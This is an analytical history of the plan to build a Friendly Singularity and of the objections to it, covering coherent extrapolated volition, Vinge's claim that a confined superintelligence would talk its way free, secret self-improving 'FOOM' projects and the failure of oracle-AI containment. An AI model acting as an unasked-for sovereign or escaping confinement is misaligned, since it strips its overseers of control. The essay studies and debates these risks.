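# The taboo against seeking a Friendly Singularity: why some researchers refuse to pursue a benevolent superintelligence

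## The aim of a Friendly Singularity and the first plan to build one (1965 to 2004)

A Friendly Singularity is an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in machine ability caused by AI improving AI) that people have deliberately steered to a good outcome for humanity. In 2000 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, adopted this as a practical goal. Others who took the prospect just as seriously replied that nobody should attempt it, or at least not a small group that had appointed itself to the task. This argument has lasted longer than the plan that started it.

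The endpoint of such an explosion is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Friendly AI is the older name for a superintelligence whose designers mean it to be benevolent towards humanity. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote most of the institute's early theory. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines Friendly AI by its actions, which must benefit humans and not harm them. The definition covers systems that can make real-world plans, however far they have advanced beyond the human level.

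Most people now speak of alignment, which is a looser term. Aligning an AI means making its goals and behavior fit what somebody wants, whether that is the company that built it, the person using it or humanity at large. An AI perfectly aligned with its owner's wishes could be disastrous for everyone else. The plans of 2000 to 2004 always called for aligning AI with humanity at large.

The term "sovereign" came into use only in the 2010s, but it describes the early plans well. A sovereign is a superintelligence that acts in the world at large on its own judgement, without waiting for orders. Yudkowsky discussed an extreme example in 2001, as one of several possible futures: an AI serving as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. Friendliness and sovereignty are separate properties, and much of the later dispute concerns people who want a friendly superintelligence that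 is not a sovereign.

### Good's argument and Vinge's

The idea is older than the institute. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced early versions to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines at some stage to take control, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described the mechanism in 1959. Good gave it its name and lasting form a few years later. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, began from the claim that humanity's survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. The argument itself is short:

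1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that leaves human intelligence far behind.
4. So the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

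By Good's definition, the machine beats every human at everything intellectual, which includes designing machines. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one achievable, and Good's premises do not settle whether the gains would hold steady or shrink. If every generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, fifty generations multiply the starting ability by about 117. If the gain halves each time (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent, however many generations follow.

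The philosopher David Chalmers split the argument into smaller steps in 2010. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, sets out his version. In it, human-level AI leads to AI above the human level because its makers can probably extend the method that produced it, and that AI leads to superintelligence by Good's route. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers meant catastrophes such as nuclear war. He thought the main obstacles would probably be ones of motivation rather than capacity, meaning that people might be able to build superintelligence but decide not to.

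In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument, including its proviso, but replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His own argument has four premises. First, several routes lead to such intelligence, including AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. Second, it would speed up progress, including the creation of still smarter minds. Third, no ban would hold, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Fourth, confinement would also fail, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers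 would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free, and built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make it weaker than competitors' unrestrained machines. Vinge concluded that if the Singularity can happen, it will, and that people can at most influence the conditions in which it starts.

Vinge's premise about bans matters most in practice, but it is also the least supported. He based it on the logic of competition and gave no historical case of a technology that governments had tried and failed to hold back. If the premise is true, refusing to build superintelligence looks like a way of choosing who builds it. The Singularity Institute reasoned from roughly this position. Vinge had compared the start of the Singularity to an avalanche that a small push can set off. He had admitted that nobody could be sure which push was the right one, but Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought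 they could work it out.

### The founding plan and how it broke

*Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia entry, dates the institute's founding to 2000 and describes its goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and turning that theory into software. This is the goal as it stood in 2005. The first plan was cruder. The institute would write a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own code, as quickly as possible; the seed would grow into a superintelligence; and the superintelligence would work out what was good and do it. (The institute has been the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013.)

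The confidence in that last step came from an argument that Yudkowsky had made in the late 1990s. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of several posts in which he later criticized his earlier thinking, he recalled believing that any superintelligence would automatically do what was "right", and would understand what was right better than people could. His supporting argument, which he had called formal, went roughly like this. If life has meaning, a mind far smarter than ours will discover that meaning and act on it. If life has no meaning, nothing the machine does makes anything worse, so that case can be ignored. He concluded that superintelligence should be built quickly.

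This is a dominance argument, meaning an argument that one act turns out at least as well as the alternatives in every possible case. Such an argument must cover every case, and this one omits the possibility that things matter to human beings for reasons that lie in human psychology, and that a superintelligence with other goals could understand those reasons completely and remain unmoved by them. In that case, the hurried project would destroy everything its builders cared about. Yudkowsky himself concluded that he had equated "right" with "an argument that would compel any mind whatever", without ever defending the equation. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he called this a mysterious view of morality.

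Yudkowsky's accounts of when he gave up this idea do not quite agree. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he put the blunder at the age of sixteen and his admission that there was a problem at twenty, which for someone born in 1979 means about 2000, the year of the founding. *Creating Friendly AI* supports an early date, because by June 2001 he was treating benevolence as something that designers have to put there. He ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because these would fail in the long run, and he assumed that nobody could hold the machine back by force. He was also already worried about the programmers, and wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all of its programmers were wrong about what that was.

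Yet Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated the real break to late 2002. He wrote that this was when he first looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had noticed the problem of Friendly AI in 2001 but kept his careful arguments for going forward at full speed, including that a project which pauses for safety will lose to projects that do not. He changed course when he came to regard failure as something that could really happen to him, and saw that even the most careful project might still kill everyone. He resolved not to proceed until he positively knew it was safe, and to say in public that he was not ready to write code.

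Yudkowsky was probably losing his belief that intelligence brings morality by 2000 or 2001, but he kept his belief that speed was worth the risk until around late 2002. These dates may be off because they rely on his memory alone. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admitted that he was unsure of the order of events, let alone the years, and that people who were present had already corrected him once.

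Readers of the 2008 post found an obvious weakness in the new position. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to be first. Another commenter answered that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. The problem is hard because both are right. If Legg's estimate holds, the careful group wins only if the careless ones suffer setbacks or somebody stops them.

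Yudkowsky still thought the institute should try to build a Friendly AI. In 2004 he argued that most people who might create a self-improving AI would kill everyone by accident, and that Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, kept lowering the skill required to do so. He knew of at most one project that took the moral problem seriously, his own. One correspondent, Samantha Atkins, asked why an AI should repair what humanity could not repair for itself. He replied that on this one occasion people could assign the moral responsibility to the Singularity Institute and its donors, who were also human. This follows an ordinary principle about emergencies, that if a disaster is coming and you are the only person who sees how to prevent it, you are responsible for preventing it. The principle applies only if the disaster is really coming and no one else sees how to prevent it, and the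 public had no way of checking either claim.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Someone who means to build a sovereign has to decide what it will do. In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that it should carry out the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. He did not claim to know how to build such an AI, and he thought choosing its goal was easier than designing it so that it would not wipe out the species while pursuing that goal. But a project that solved every other problem would still fail if it gave its AI a bad goal.

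The proposal starts from a distinction between a decision and a volition. Yudkowsky imagined a man named Fred who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His decision is for A, but in a plain sense he wants B, because he would have asked for it had he known. His volition is what he would want under better conditions, and CEV is an attempt to work out the volition of everyone at once.

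The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive when it starts, then about six billion people. Animals are not included at first, although the extrapolated population could decide to include them. The programmers and especially wise people get no extra weight. When Atkins suggested that a rare individual might have a better vision than the crowd, Yudkowsky answered that if the best people are not good enough, their wishes need extrapolating too, and then one may as well extrapolate everyone's.

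The AI would then model what each person would want if they "knew more", could think faster, came closer to being the person they wish to be, and had spent longer developing alongside everyone else. The diamond example illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster covers conclusions that a person would reach with another week to consider. The third condition covers the ways people wish they were different. Suppose that Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others, when in truth he hates Steve. Suppose also that Fred believes hatred is no reason to kill, and hopes to be free of it some day. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Fred's volition excludes the murder even though he has decided to commit it. The last condition is there because people form their values by arguing and living with others, so a model of each person in isolation would get those values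 wrong.

Yudkowsky named three ways the modelling could go badly. "Spread" is unpredictability, when the person might come to want any of several things. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as with someone who would not want a banana if he got one and would resent not getting one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, ranging from a wish he would agree with at once to one he would find incomprehensible.

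Finally, the AI would look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among wishes that are neither muddled nor spread, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence depends on how strong and clear the wishes are, as well as on how many people hold them. A firm preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. The wishes of our distant future selves would also count for more when they forbid something than when they ask for it. If those future selves prized cheesecake for reasons that no one today could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

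Opposed wishes can sometimes converge, as in an example from *Creating Friendly AI* about an invented planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want to drive on the right and the Sinisters on the left. Both want fewer people to die in traffic, and each believes that its own side is safer. Suppose that driving on the right halves the number of accidents. If the Sinisters knew this, and were free of the party loyalty that on reflection they would rather not have, almost all of them would want to drive on the right too, and the AI could act on that shared wish.

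People can also disagree without disputing any facts. Suppose that after all the learning and reflection, half of humanity firmly wants an end to death from old age. The other half just as firmly wants everyone's life to keep its natural limit, because it thinks a world of the undying would lose what makes life worth having. Neither half is muddled, and neither would come to regret its view. Their wishes do not cohere, so the AI does nothing either to end ageing or to preserve it. It may still act on something narrower that both halves want, such as preventing a nuclear war. Yudkowsky had a strong opinion on this subject, naming ageing and death as a rule of nature he would like to see reversed, but under his own scheme that opinion would count for one part in six billion.

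If the AI found no coherence anywhere, that would mean humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense. The AI must then stop rather than force an answer, whether by leaving the question open, calling a programmer or shutting itself down in an orderly way. If it did find coherence, the result need not be permanent. CEV was an "initial dynamic", a first procedure whose main purpose was to find out what procedure people would prefer, and they might prefer a constitution, a different AI or none at all. Two days after writing his rules about coherence and influence, Yudkowsky demoted them because the programmers' first draft might prove impossible to replace if changing the rules required broad compromise.

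All this machinery was meant to keep the programmers from imposing their own values, for a technical reason as well as a moral one. What people care about can be written as a sum of components, U1 + U2 + U3 and so on, with hundreds of terms. A programmer who gives the AI ten good principles supplies rough copies of the first ten terms. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI gives no weight to terms 11 to 245 and will sacrifice any of them for a small gain on the first ten. Such an AI might take away people's liberty to keep them safe, because liberty was not among the ten principles.

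Yudkowsky explained the moral reason with a thought experiment. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were writing a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. They would not listen if he told them to adopt his values, just as he would not listen if they told him to implement the Qur'an. The only advice either side could accept was to distrust one's present self, to extrapolate, and to include the whole world, so he proposed to follow it himself. Once CEV was running, the programmers would be allowed to shut it down but not to steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no. If the answer was no, they might try another definition, up to three attempts in all. He thought anyone who needed more was incompetent. He calculated that three attempts would give the programmers 1.6 bits of influence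 over the future (the base-two logarithm of three).

This answers the charge of imposing one's own values better than critics usually allow, though Yudkowsky acknowledged that the answer is incomplete. The programmers choose how to define "knew more" in code, and different choices might lead to different futures. They also make the decision to hand the choice to humanity. The scheme doesn't guarantee anyone's rights either. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc and 20 per cent another, the larger bloc might vote to disenfranchise the smaller. A libertarian correspondent found this alarming and objected repeatedly. Yudkowsky replied that writing in a bill of rights would mean taking over the world, and that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

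The scheme's weakest point is consent. Nobody votes for CEV, and it is based on a prediction of people who do not exist yet and may never exist. Yudkowsky recognized this danger when humans claim to speak for others. He wrote that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to serve that person's volition while the person protests. He exempted the AI because he expected it to extrapolate far more reliably than people do and to lack their evolved desire to run other people's lives. But those reasons can reassure only someone who already trusts the AI, so they don't establish that it should be trusted.

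Sympathisers thought the plan was workable. *How to get that Friendly Singularity*, a LessWrong post, described a research programme in which an AI first infers the goals built into human decision-making and then turns itself into an ideal moral agent with those goals. Its author, who admitted to presenting "what my Inner Eliezer thinks", saw very hard problems in the programme but nothing clearly impossible. One of the changes he wanted was for human scientists to help find out what humans value, rather than leaving all of that work to the AI.

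### Four refusals

People who say that nobody should attempt a Friendly Singularity may mean any of four things, and an argument for one of them often doesn't support the others.

The most sweeping view is that nobody should ever build a superintelligence, however good their intentions or engineering. The technologist Bill Joy came close to this view in 2000, when he called for giving up some lines of research. Anyone who holds it has to answer Vinge's claim that bans only change who builds one first. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought that claim sound enough to mark both relinquishment and regulation with a minus sign in his table of contents.

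Some people refuse more patiently, saying that nobody should build a Friendly Singularity without proof of safety and public consent. People often hold one of these conditions without the other. After 2002 Yudkowsky held something close to the first. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Ben Goertzel reconstructed the institute's view that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably improve itself very fast and end up with values that leave no room for humans. Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, granted that the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them. Nobody championed public consent in the same way at the institute, where extrapolation was meant to take the place of a vote.

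Another objection is that no small group should build a superintelligence on behalf of everyone. Putting a legitimate public body in charge might answer it, but proving the machine safe would not. Bill Hibbard and Wei Dai later pressed versions of this objection against the institute. CEV answers half of it by settling whose values the machine would serve, but leaves a handful of programmers to decide whether and when to switch the machine on. By 2013 the institute's circle was less insistent that the institute do the work itself. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", so long as the project doing it showed a level of concern far beyond anything then visible. That would allow more groups to build the machine, but still give the public no say in which ones.

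People who hold the narrowest form of the refusal accept building powerful AI, but not as a benevolent ruler. They can support AI that cures diseases or carries out large tasks that its operators choose, the idea behind what was later called Task AGI. They would reject CEV even if it worked perfectly. Yudkowsky could reply that he wanted the AI to administer "emergency first aid" to civilisation and leave people to grow up by themselves, and that humanity would never hand its destiny to an outside god. People who hold this refusal will ask who decides when the emergency is over.

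Any of the four can be an argument or become a taboo, a norm that rules out an aim whatever benefits it promises. You cannot tell which it is from the wording. Someone may conclude that "nobody should ever build it" after carefully estimating that the risk can never fall far enough, and should reconsider if that estimate changes. "Not without proof of safety" sounds open to evidence, but it works as a taboo if the person who says it would reject any possible proof. One test is to ask what would change the person's mind, and then see whether it does. Another is whether, when someone raises the possibility, people dispute the case or treat raising it as a sign of bad character. People who hold a taboo also will not say how large a benefit would justify an exception, and may find the question offensive.

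The strictest rule in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper was not a taboo by that last measure. Members of SL4, the mailing list where much of this discussion took place, could no longer speculate about what kind of world CEV would produce unless they had donated to the Singularity Institute. He feared that they would enjoy speculating too much to do useful work. A donation of $10 allowed a member to speculate for 48 hours, and $1,000 allowed it until the Singularity.

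## The first objections: one small group acting for everyone (2000 to 2013)

### Giving up the research

The broadest objection came in 2000, the year the institute was founded. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an article in Wired calling for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He was concerned about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single atoms) and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or malicious act might spread across the world. Joy expected computers to match the raw power of the human brain by about 2030, and he worried that his own work might supply the tools for building a species that replaces ours. He had spent his career struggling to make software reliable, and he thought people overestimate how well they can design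 things.

Joy's main historical example was the atomic bomb. Physicists began work on it because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, and they continued after Germany had surrendered. By Joy's account, they went ahead with the first test after a revised calculation put the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere at three in a million. A secret project thus accepted that risk on behalf of everyone alive. Joy also recalled that in 1946 the United Nations received a plan to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency. UN members never adopted it, and the arms race followed.

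Joy's critics mostly argued that relinquishment could not be enforced. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He asked how anyone would stop every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies whose medical and material benefits billions of people need. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought coercion would make it a dystopia.

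The inventor Ray Kurzweil took these dangers seriously and had helped bring them to Joy's attention. But Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. He wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. For example, the Foresight Institute had proposed a guideline asking nanotechnologists not to build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Another safeguard would make tiny machines fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server, so that none could multiply alone.

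These rules target one dangerous property without restricting the rest of the field. Kurzweil offered no such rule for superintelligent machines, and it is hard to think of one. The dangerous properties would presumably be a machine's ability to improve itself and to act without supervision, which are a large part of why anyone would want it.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, rejected Joy's proposal for a different reason. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he called it arrogant to think that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do, and more arrogant still to think that human reasoning can determine the course of the universe. He was criticizing Joy, but his objection applies more strongly to the Singularity Institute, which had to believe it could correctly predict how a superintelligence would behave, while Joy only had to believe that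 some research was too dangerous to continue.

### Who owns the machine

Joy would have stopped the institute along with everyone else. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, assumed that somebody would build superintelligence and asked who would control the builders. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) began with the views of the institute (SIAI) on regulation. The institute had written that any rules Congress passed would probably be "completely unworkable" and were hardly needed, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to be able to handle the problems of Friendly AI. Hibbard replied that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals".

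He thought individual researchers would make the breakthroughs, and that many of them would want their AI to serve everybody. But wealthy organisations would get the ideas by hiring the researchers, buying the work or reading it once it was public. A government might seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on these organisations' five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's five-thousand-dollar desktop. A company would then give its AI the goal of profit, and a government would give its AI the goal of political and military power, whatever the researchers had intended.

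This is a strong answer to the institute, which confused ability with motive when it argued against regulation. The brightest researchers may well be the best at making an AI do what somebody intends, but their skill is no guide to what their employer intends. Hibbard was also right about ownership, since large companies now build the leading systems on hardware that costs billions of dollars.

He called for a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared this to the laws that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers. The plan is weak because he expected governments to be among the worst offenders. Voters can in principle restrain their own government, but an agency in Washington cannot inspect a foreign army's computers, and Vinge had already argued that a ban in one place only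 changes who builds the machine.

Hibbard found that the technical guidelines gave powerful owners the same opportunity. The guidelines required designers to let the AI correct its own "mistaken" goals and to follow the "programmers' intentions", but they set no rigorous standard for either term, so an owner could define both to suit itself. He added that the institute's definition of friendliness required an AI to understand most human minds well enough to break them down into layers. Only a superintelligence could do that, so until it became one, the AI would learn under whatever values its programmers had chosen. CEV, which Yudkowsky published a year later, has a similar gap, because someone has to write the first version of the procedure.

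In earlier work, Hibbard had also proposed training simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky's best-known answer was that a superintelligence with such a goal might fill space with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, since these would satisfy the learned test with far fewer resources than making anyone happy would take. This is a good reply to the proposal, but it is irrelevant to whether a public agency should oversee the work. On oversight, the institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did.

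The exchange ended with Hibbard accusing the institute of contempt for democracy, based on contempt for the general public, and saying it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. The charge is only partly fair to Yudkowsky, since CEV would count everyone's wishes equally, though it gave nobody a vote on the project itself.

### Taking power in order to share it

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and they later collected the posts in a book. The objection to a small group acting for everyone depends heavily on the answer. Hanson expected many organisations to advance together and trade with one another, in which case no team could ever choose for everyone. But if one AI could improve itself in private until nothing else could resist it, whoever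 wrote its goals would already have made that choice.

Yudkowsky expected the second, and called it a "FOOM". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he noted that a processor of the time could perform about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. That range is narrow on a machine's scale, so he thought a rapid rise, if one happened at all, would probably seem fast to humans. His argument would still hold if the rise took two years rather than a week.

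He wrote that it was unfair to call his plan for that moment total war on the rest of humanity, or to call the result "a God to rule over us all". He complained that he had repeatedly said the "good guys" would have the AI carry out CEV, not write their own politics into it. He pictured a good outcome as an AI that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally disappears when nobody needs it, but he added that he was barred from programming even that preference into the machine.

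Hanson disagreed, arguing in a comment below the post that a wish to have the world run by a procedure that considers everyone's wishes is still one person's wish. He compared it to loving whichever woman a panel of judges selects, rather than loving Suzy, and wrote that "even very meta loves are loves". The person with this wish may think that others should be grateful, he said, but many of them would see the attempt to create such an AI "as an act of war against them".

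Yudkowsky answered that a person who volunteers to cut a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as one who grabs the whole pie. By Hanson's logic, he wrote, one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. Yudkowsky was right that the two people with the pie differ. But Hanson was objecting to an earlier step, picking up the knife without asking the others, and sharing the pie equally doesn't give someone the right to cut it.

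Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the rest of the world would notice the AI's rise. Hanson pointed out that if the rise took two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but has been done. If he was right, the project might survive only because its opponents would learn of it too late to object. A reader asked what the team would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the others changed the CEV code. Another suggested that a programmer who cared enough to keep the secret might also care enough to kill a colleague who was getting the code wrong. Nobody in the thread offered a procedure for settling such disputes, which the team would have to settle on behalf of several billion people.

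### Whether the job needed doing, and whether anyone could do it

Several AI researchers denied that the world needed rescuing in this way. In 2010 Ben Goertzel distinguished the institute's "Scary Idea" from the milder claim that advanced AI carries risks, possibly including human extinction. He complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding the argument clearly laid out. He had to construct it himself before he could reject it. This was embarrassing for a group that prized careful reasoning. It also mattered for trust, because outsiders could hardly judge whether the emergency was real without a clear written case for it.

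In the discussion that followed, forum users debated the institute's premise that a superintelligence without human values would have no reason to keep people around. Some pointed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at every task gains by trading, because time spent on one job is time lost to another. A reader named Nesov answered that this assumes you cannot turn your trading partner into something else. A superintelligence might be able to rearrange the matter in a human body into machinery that does more work than the human did, and it would then gain less from trade. The exchange supports the institute on this premise, but not on the premise of very fast self-improvement, which Goertzel also rejected.

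Pei Wang, another researcher working on general AI, thought Yudkowsky's approach was misconceived. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* he argued that if intelligence is adaptive, an AI becomes friendly mainly through proper education, and nobody can design a safe one in advance, just as nobody can require parents to have only children who will never become criminals. He also said that most researchers in the field did not accept the approach but had not bothered to criticise it. Societies survive their criminals because the criminals are outnumbered and no cleverer than everyone else, so Wang's comparison works only if a badly raised AI stays about as weak as a badly raised child.

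In 2011, Goertzel suggested that people would more likely need an "AI Nanny" than a Friendly AI. This alarmed Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, who wrote *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. They thought individual liberty would lose its meaning if machines knew better than people what was good for them. But their main argument was that nobody could build a machine guaranteed to behave well, because people would first have to "solve" ethics, which they had not done in more than two thousand years of trying.

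Keiper and Schulman imagined a robot that is babysitting when one of the children asks for a bowl of ice cream. Fat and sugar are bad for the child, but so is a diet with too little fat. The child may have eaten dinner already, or may be terribly sad. If the child starts eating without permission, the robot has to decide whether to intervene and how much force to use. In a more serious example, one person is about to shoot another, and an armed robot can prevent it only by killing the gunman. The gunman may be a police officer, and the intended victim may be a danger to others. Better predictions would help with some questions, such as how the ice cream would affect the child, but the robot would still not know how to rank the outcomes when all of them are bad. Keiper and Schulman held that such dilemmas are a permanent part of moral life.

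Keiper and Schulman's essay criticized an outdated definition, under which a friendly being does what you ask and avoids causing involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of someone's personal environment. Yudkowsky had given up on such short lists years before, and CEV did not require anyone to solve ethics first.

The gunman case is still a problem for CEV. If humanity's extrapolated wishes do not agree about whether to shoot, the AI holds back, and the victim dies. Yudkowsky could defend this as the cautious default, since humanity would be no worse off than if nobody had built the AI. But an AI with the power to intervene anywhere would face such cases constantly, and its inaction would start to look like a policy that the people who wrote the default had chosen.

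### The largest bet in the world

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, published a long critique of the institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reprinted the first part for discussion on LessWrong.

Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built an AI far beyond human intelligence and had a formal argument, which it believed airtight, that the AI's goal was Friendly. He also supposed that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance that switching the AI on would lead to an outcome essentially as bad as that of an unfriendly AI at more than 90 per cent. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure.

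He did have a list of things that could go wrong:

- The proof might contain a mistake.
- The formal definition of "safe" might fail to capture the values that the programmers had in mind.
- The definition might capture those values perfectly, and the values might themselves turn out to be catastrophic in a way that nobody had foreseen.
- The goal might be fine while the AI's picture of the world was wrong, in a way that came to light only after it had made large changes to its surroundings.

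The institute's own reasoning implied that even a small error in any of these places would probably be fatal. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail when the planners get no feedback. Engineers can test a bridge and doctors can run a trial, but the institute proposed to rely entirely on a theory that nobody could test first.

One reader replied that Friendliness is hard, but that failing to try is worse because an unfriendly AI is then almost certain. This reply has some merit, but it works only if the choice is between careless projects and a careful one. Suppose, for illustration, that careless projects end in disaster 99 times in 100 and the careful one 90 times in 100. The careful project is then ten times as likely to succeed, and Karnofsky's 90 per cent becomes an argument for funding it.

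Other readers doubted even that comparison, because a failed attempt at Friendliness might be worse than no attempt. An AI that cares nothing for people might kill them, but an AI built around human values, with one of them reversed by mistake, might keep people alive in a state worse than death. One of these readers thought the easiest way to produce an evil AI was to try for a good one and "get the sign of something wrong". Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that "most math kills you quietly, neatly, and cleanly", meaning that nearly all wrong goals lead to extinction and very few to torment. But his critics were worried specifically about wrong goals that come very close to what people value.

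Karnofsky wanted a third option, which was to build AI as a tool instead of an agent. He defined an agent as a system that acts on the world to achieve a goal, and a tool as one that works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. Route-planning software is a tool because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. He thought tools were safer than even the best-designed agents, and that the institute increased the risk by encouraging people to build agents.

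Yudkowsky, replying for the institute that summer, argued that a driver can check a suggested route because everybody knows what a good route is, but a machine that recommends a plan for curing cancer has to search an enormous number of plans, rank them, and choose which consequences to mention. Choosing well requires knowing which consequences people care about, and that brings back much of the Friendliness problem. He thought tools might be useful, but that only specialists in Friendly AI could tell whether a given one was safe.

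Commenters on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a 2012 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, had a related argument about "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute doubted that anyone would manage to build a Friendly AI in time, and he wanted to steer dangerous projects towards oracles. These would allow experiments and might give people time to see that superintelligence was possible while everyone was still alive. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, answered that an oracle is much closer to an unfriendly agent than to a Friendly AI. Once the knowledge spread, somebody would fail to contain an oracle or deliberately turn one into an agent. Dai's reply shows that safe tools are not enough unless someone also stops other people from modifying them.

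Muehlhauser's post also listed questions the institute had yet to answer, including how to be sure that a Friendly AI team would be altruistic. The Oxford researcher suggested three ways: "Do it ourselves", make altruism normal in the field, or make it serve the researchers' own interests. The last two at least try to deal with Hibbard's objection, but the first is what he was objecting to.

### Whether a team could know enough to launch

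Dai had been pressing the institute to say how talented a team would have to be before its attempt to build a Friendly AI did more good than harm. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, answered that talent was probably the wrong thing to look at, because more talented people are more likely to achieve both good and bad outcomes. He cared more about the team's motives, rationality and organisation. If all of those were right, he expected the team to adopt very high standards of proof. A main purpose of keeping the team small was to have a group that "can actually stop and abandon a line of research" when it could not show that a design was safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire".

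Dai was less worried about designs that the team could not prove safe than about designs that it could. In cryptography, he wrote, people regularly prove a system secure and then find that the proof is wrong, or that their formal definition of security left something out. This still happens after decades of practice. Proving an AI Friendly looked harder to him, probably by a large margin, and nobody would have decades in which to improve the methods. (Karnofsky quoted this comment in support of his first objection, and thought it understated the danger.)

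In 2013 Dai returned to Shulman's remark in a post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. He argued that a Friendly AI design rests on many philosophical assumptions, some of which may have gone unnoticed, and that many of them may become permanent if the AI takes over. Philosophers have fully solved almost none of their important problems, so a team that believes it has final answers to a whole range of them is probably mistaken, however careful it has been. Dai also asked why a team should aim for a very high standard of proof if we can foresee that it will never reach it.

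An invented example helps separate the two men's claims. The team reviews 1,000 designs for a Friendly AI, of which 100 are sound. It passes all 100 sound designs and 20 per cent of the 900 flawed ones, or 180. Of the 280 designs that pass, only 100 are sound, so the probability that any one of them is sound is about 0.36.

Shulman's point holds in this example, because the review stops 720 disasters that a careless team would have launched. Dai's point holds too, because a team that launches a design after it passes will still probably destroy the world. If a stricter review passes only 2 per cent of flawed designs, then 18 get through, and a design that passes is sound with probability 100 divided by 118, or about 0.85. That is much better, but it still leaves about a 15 per cent chance of disaster, which few people would accept on a flight.

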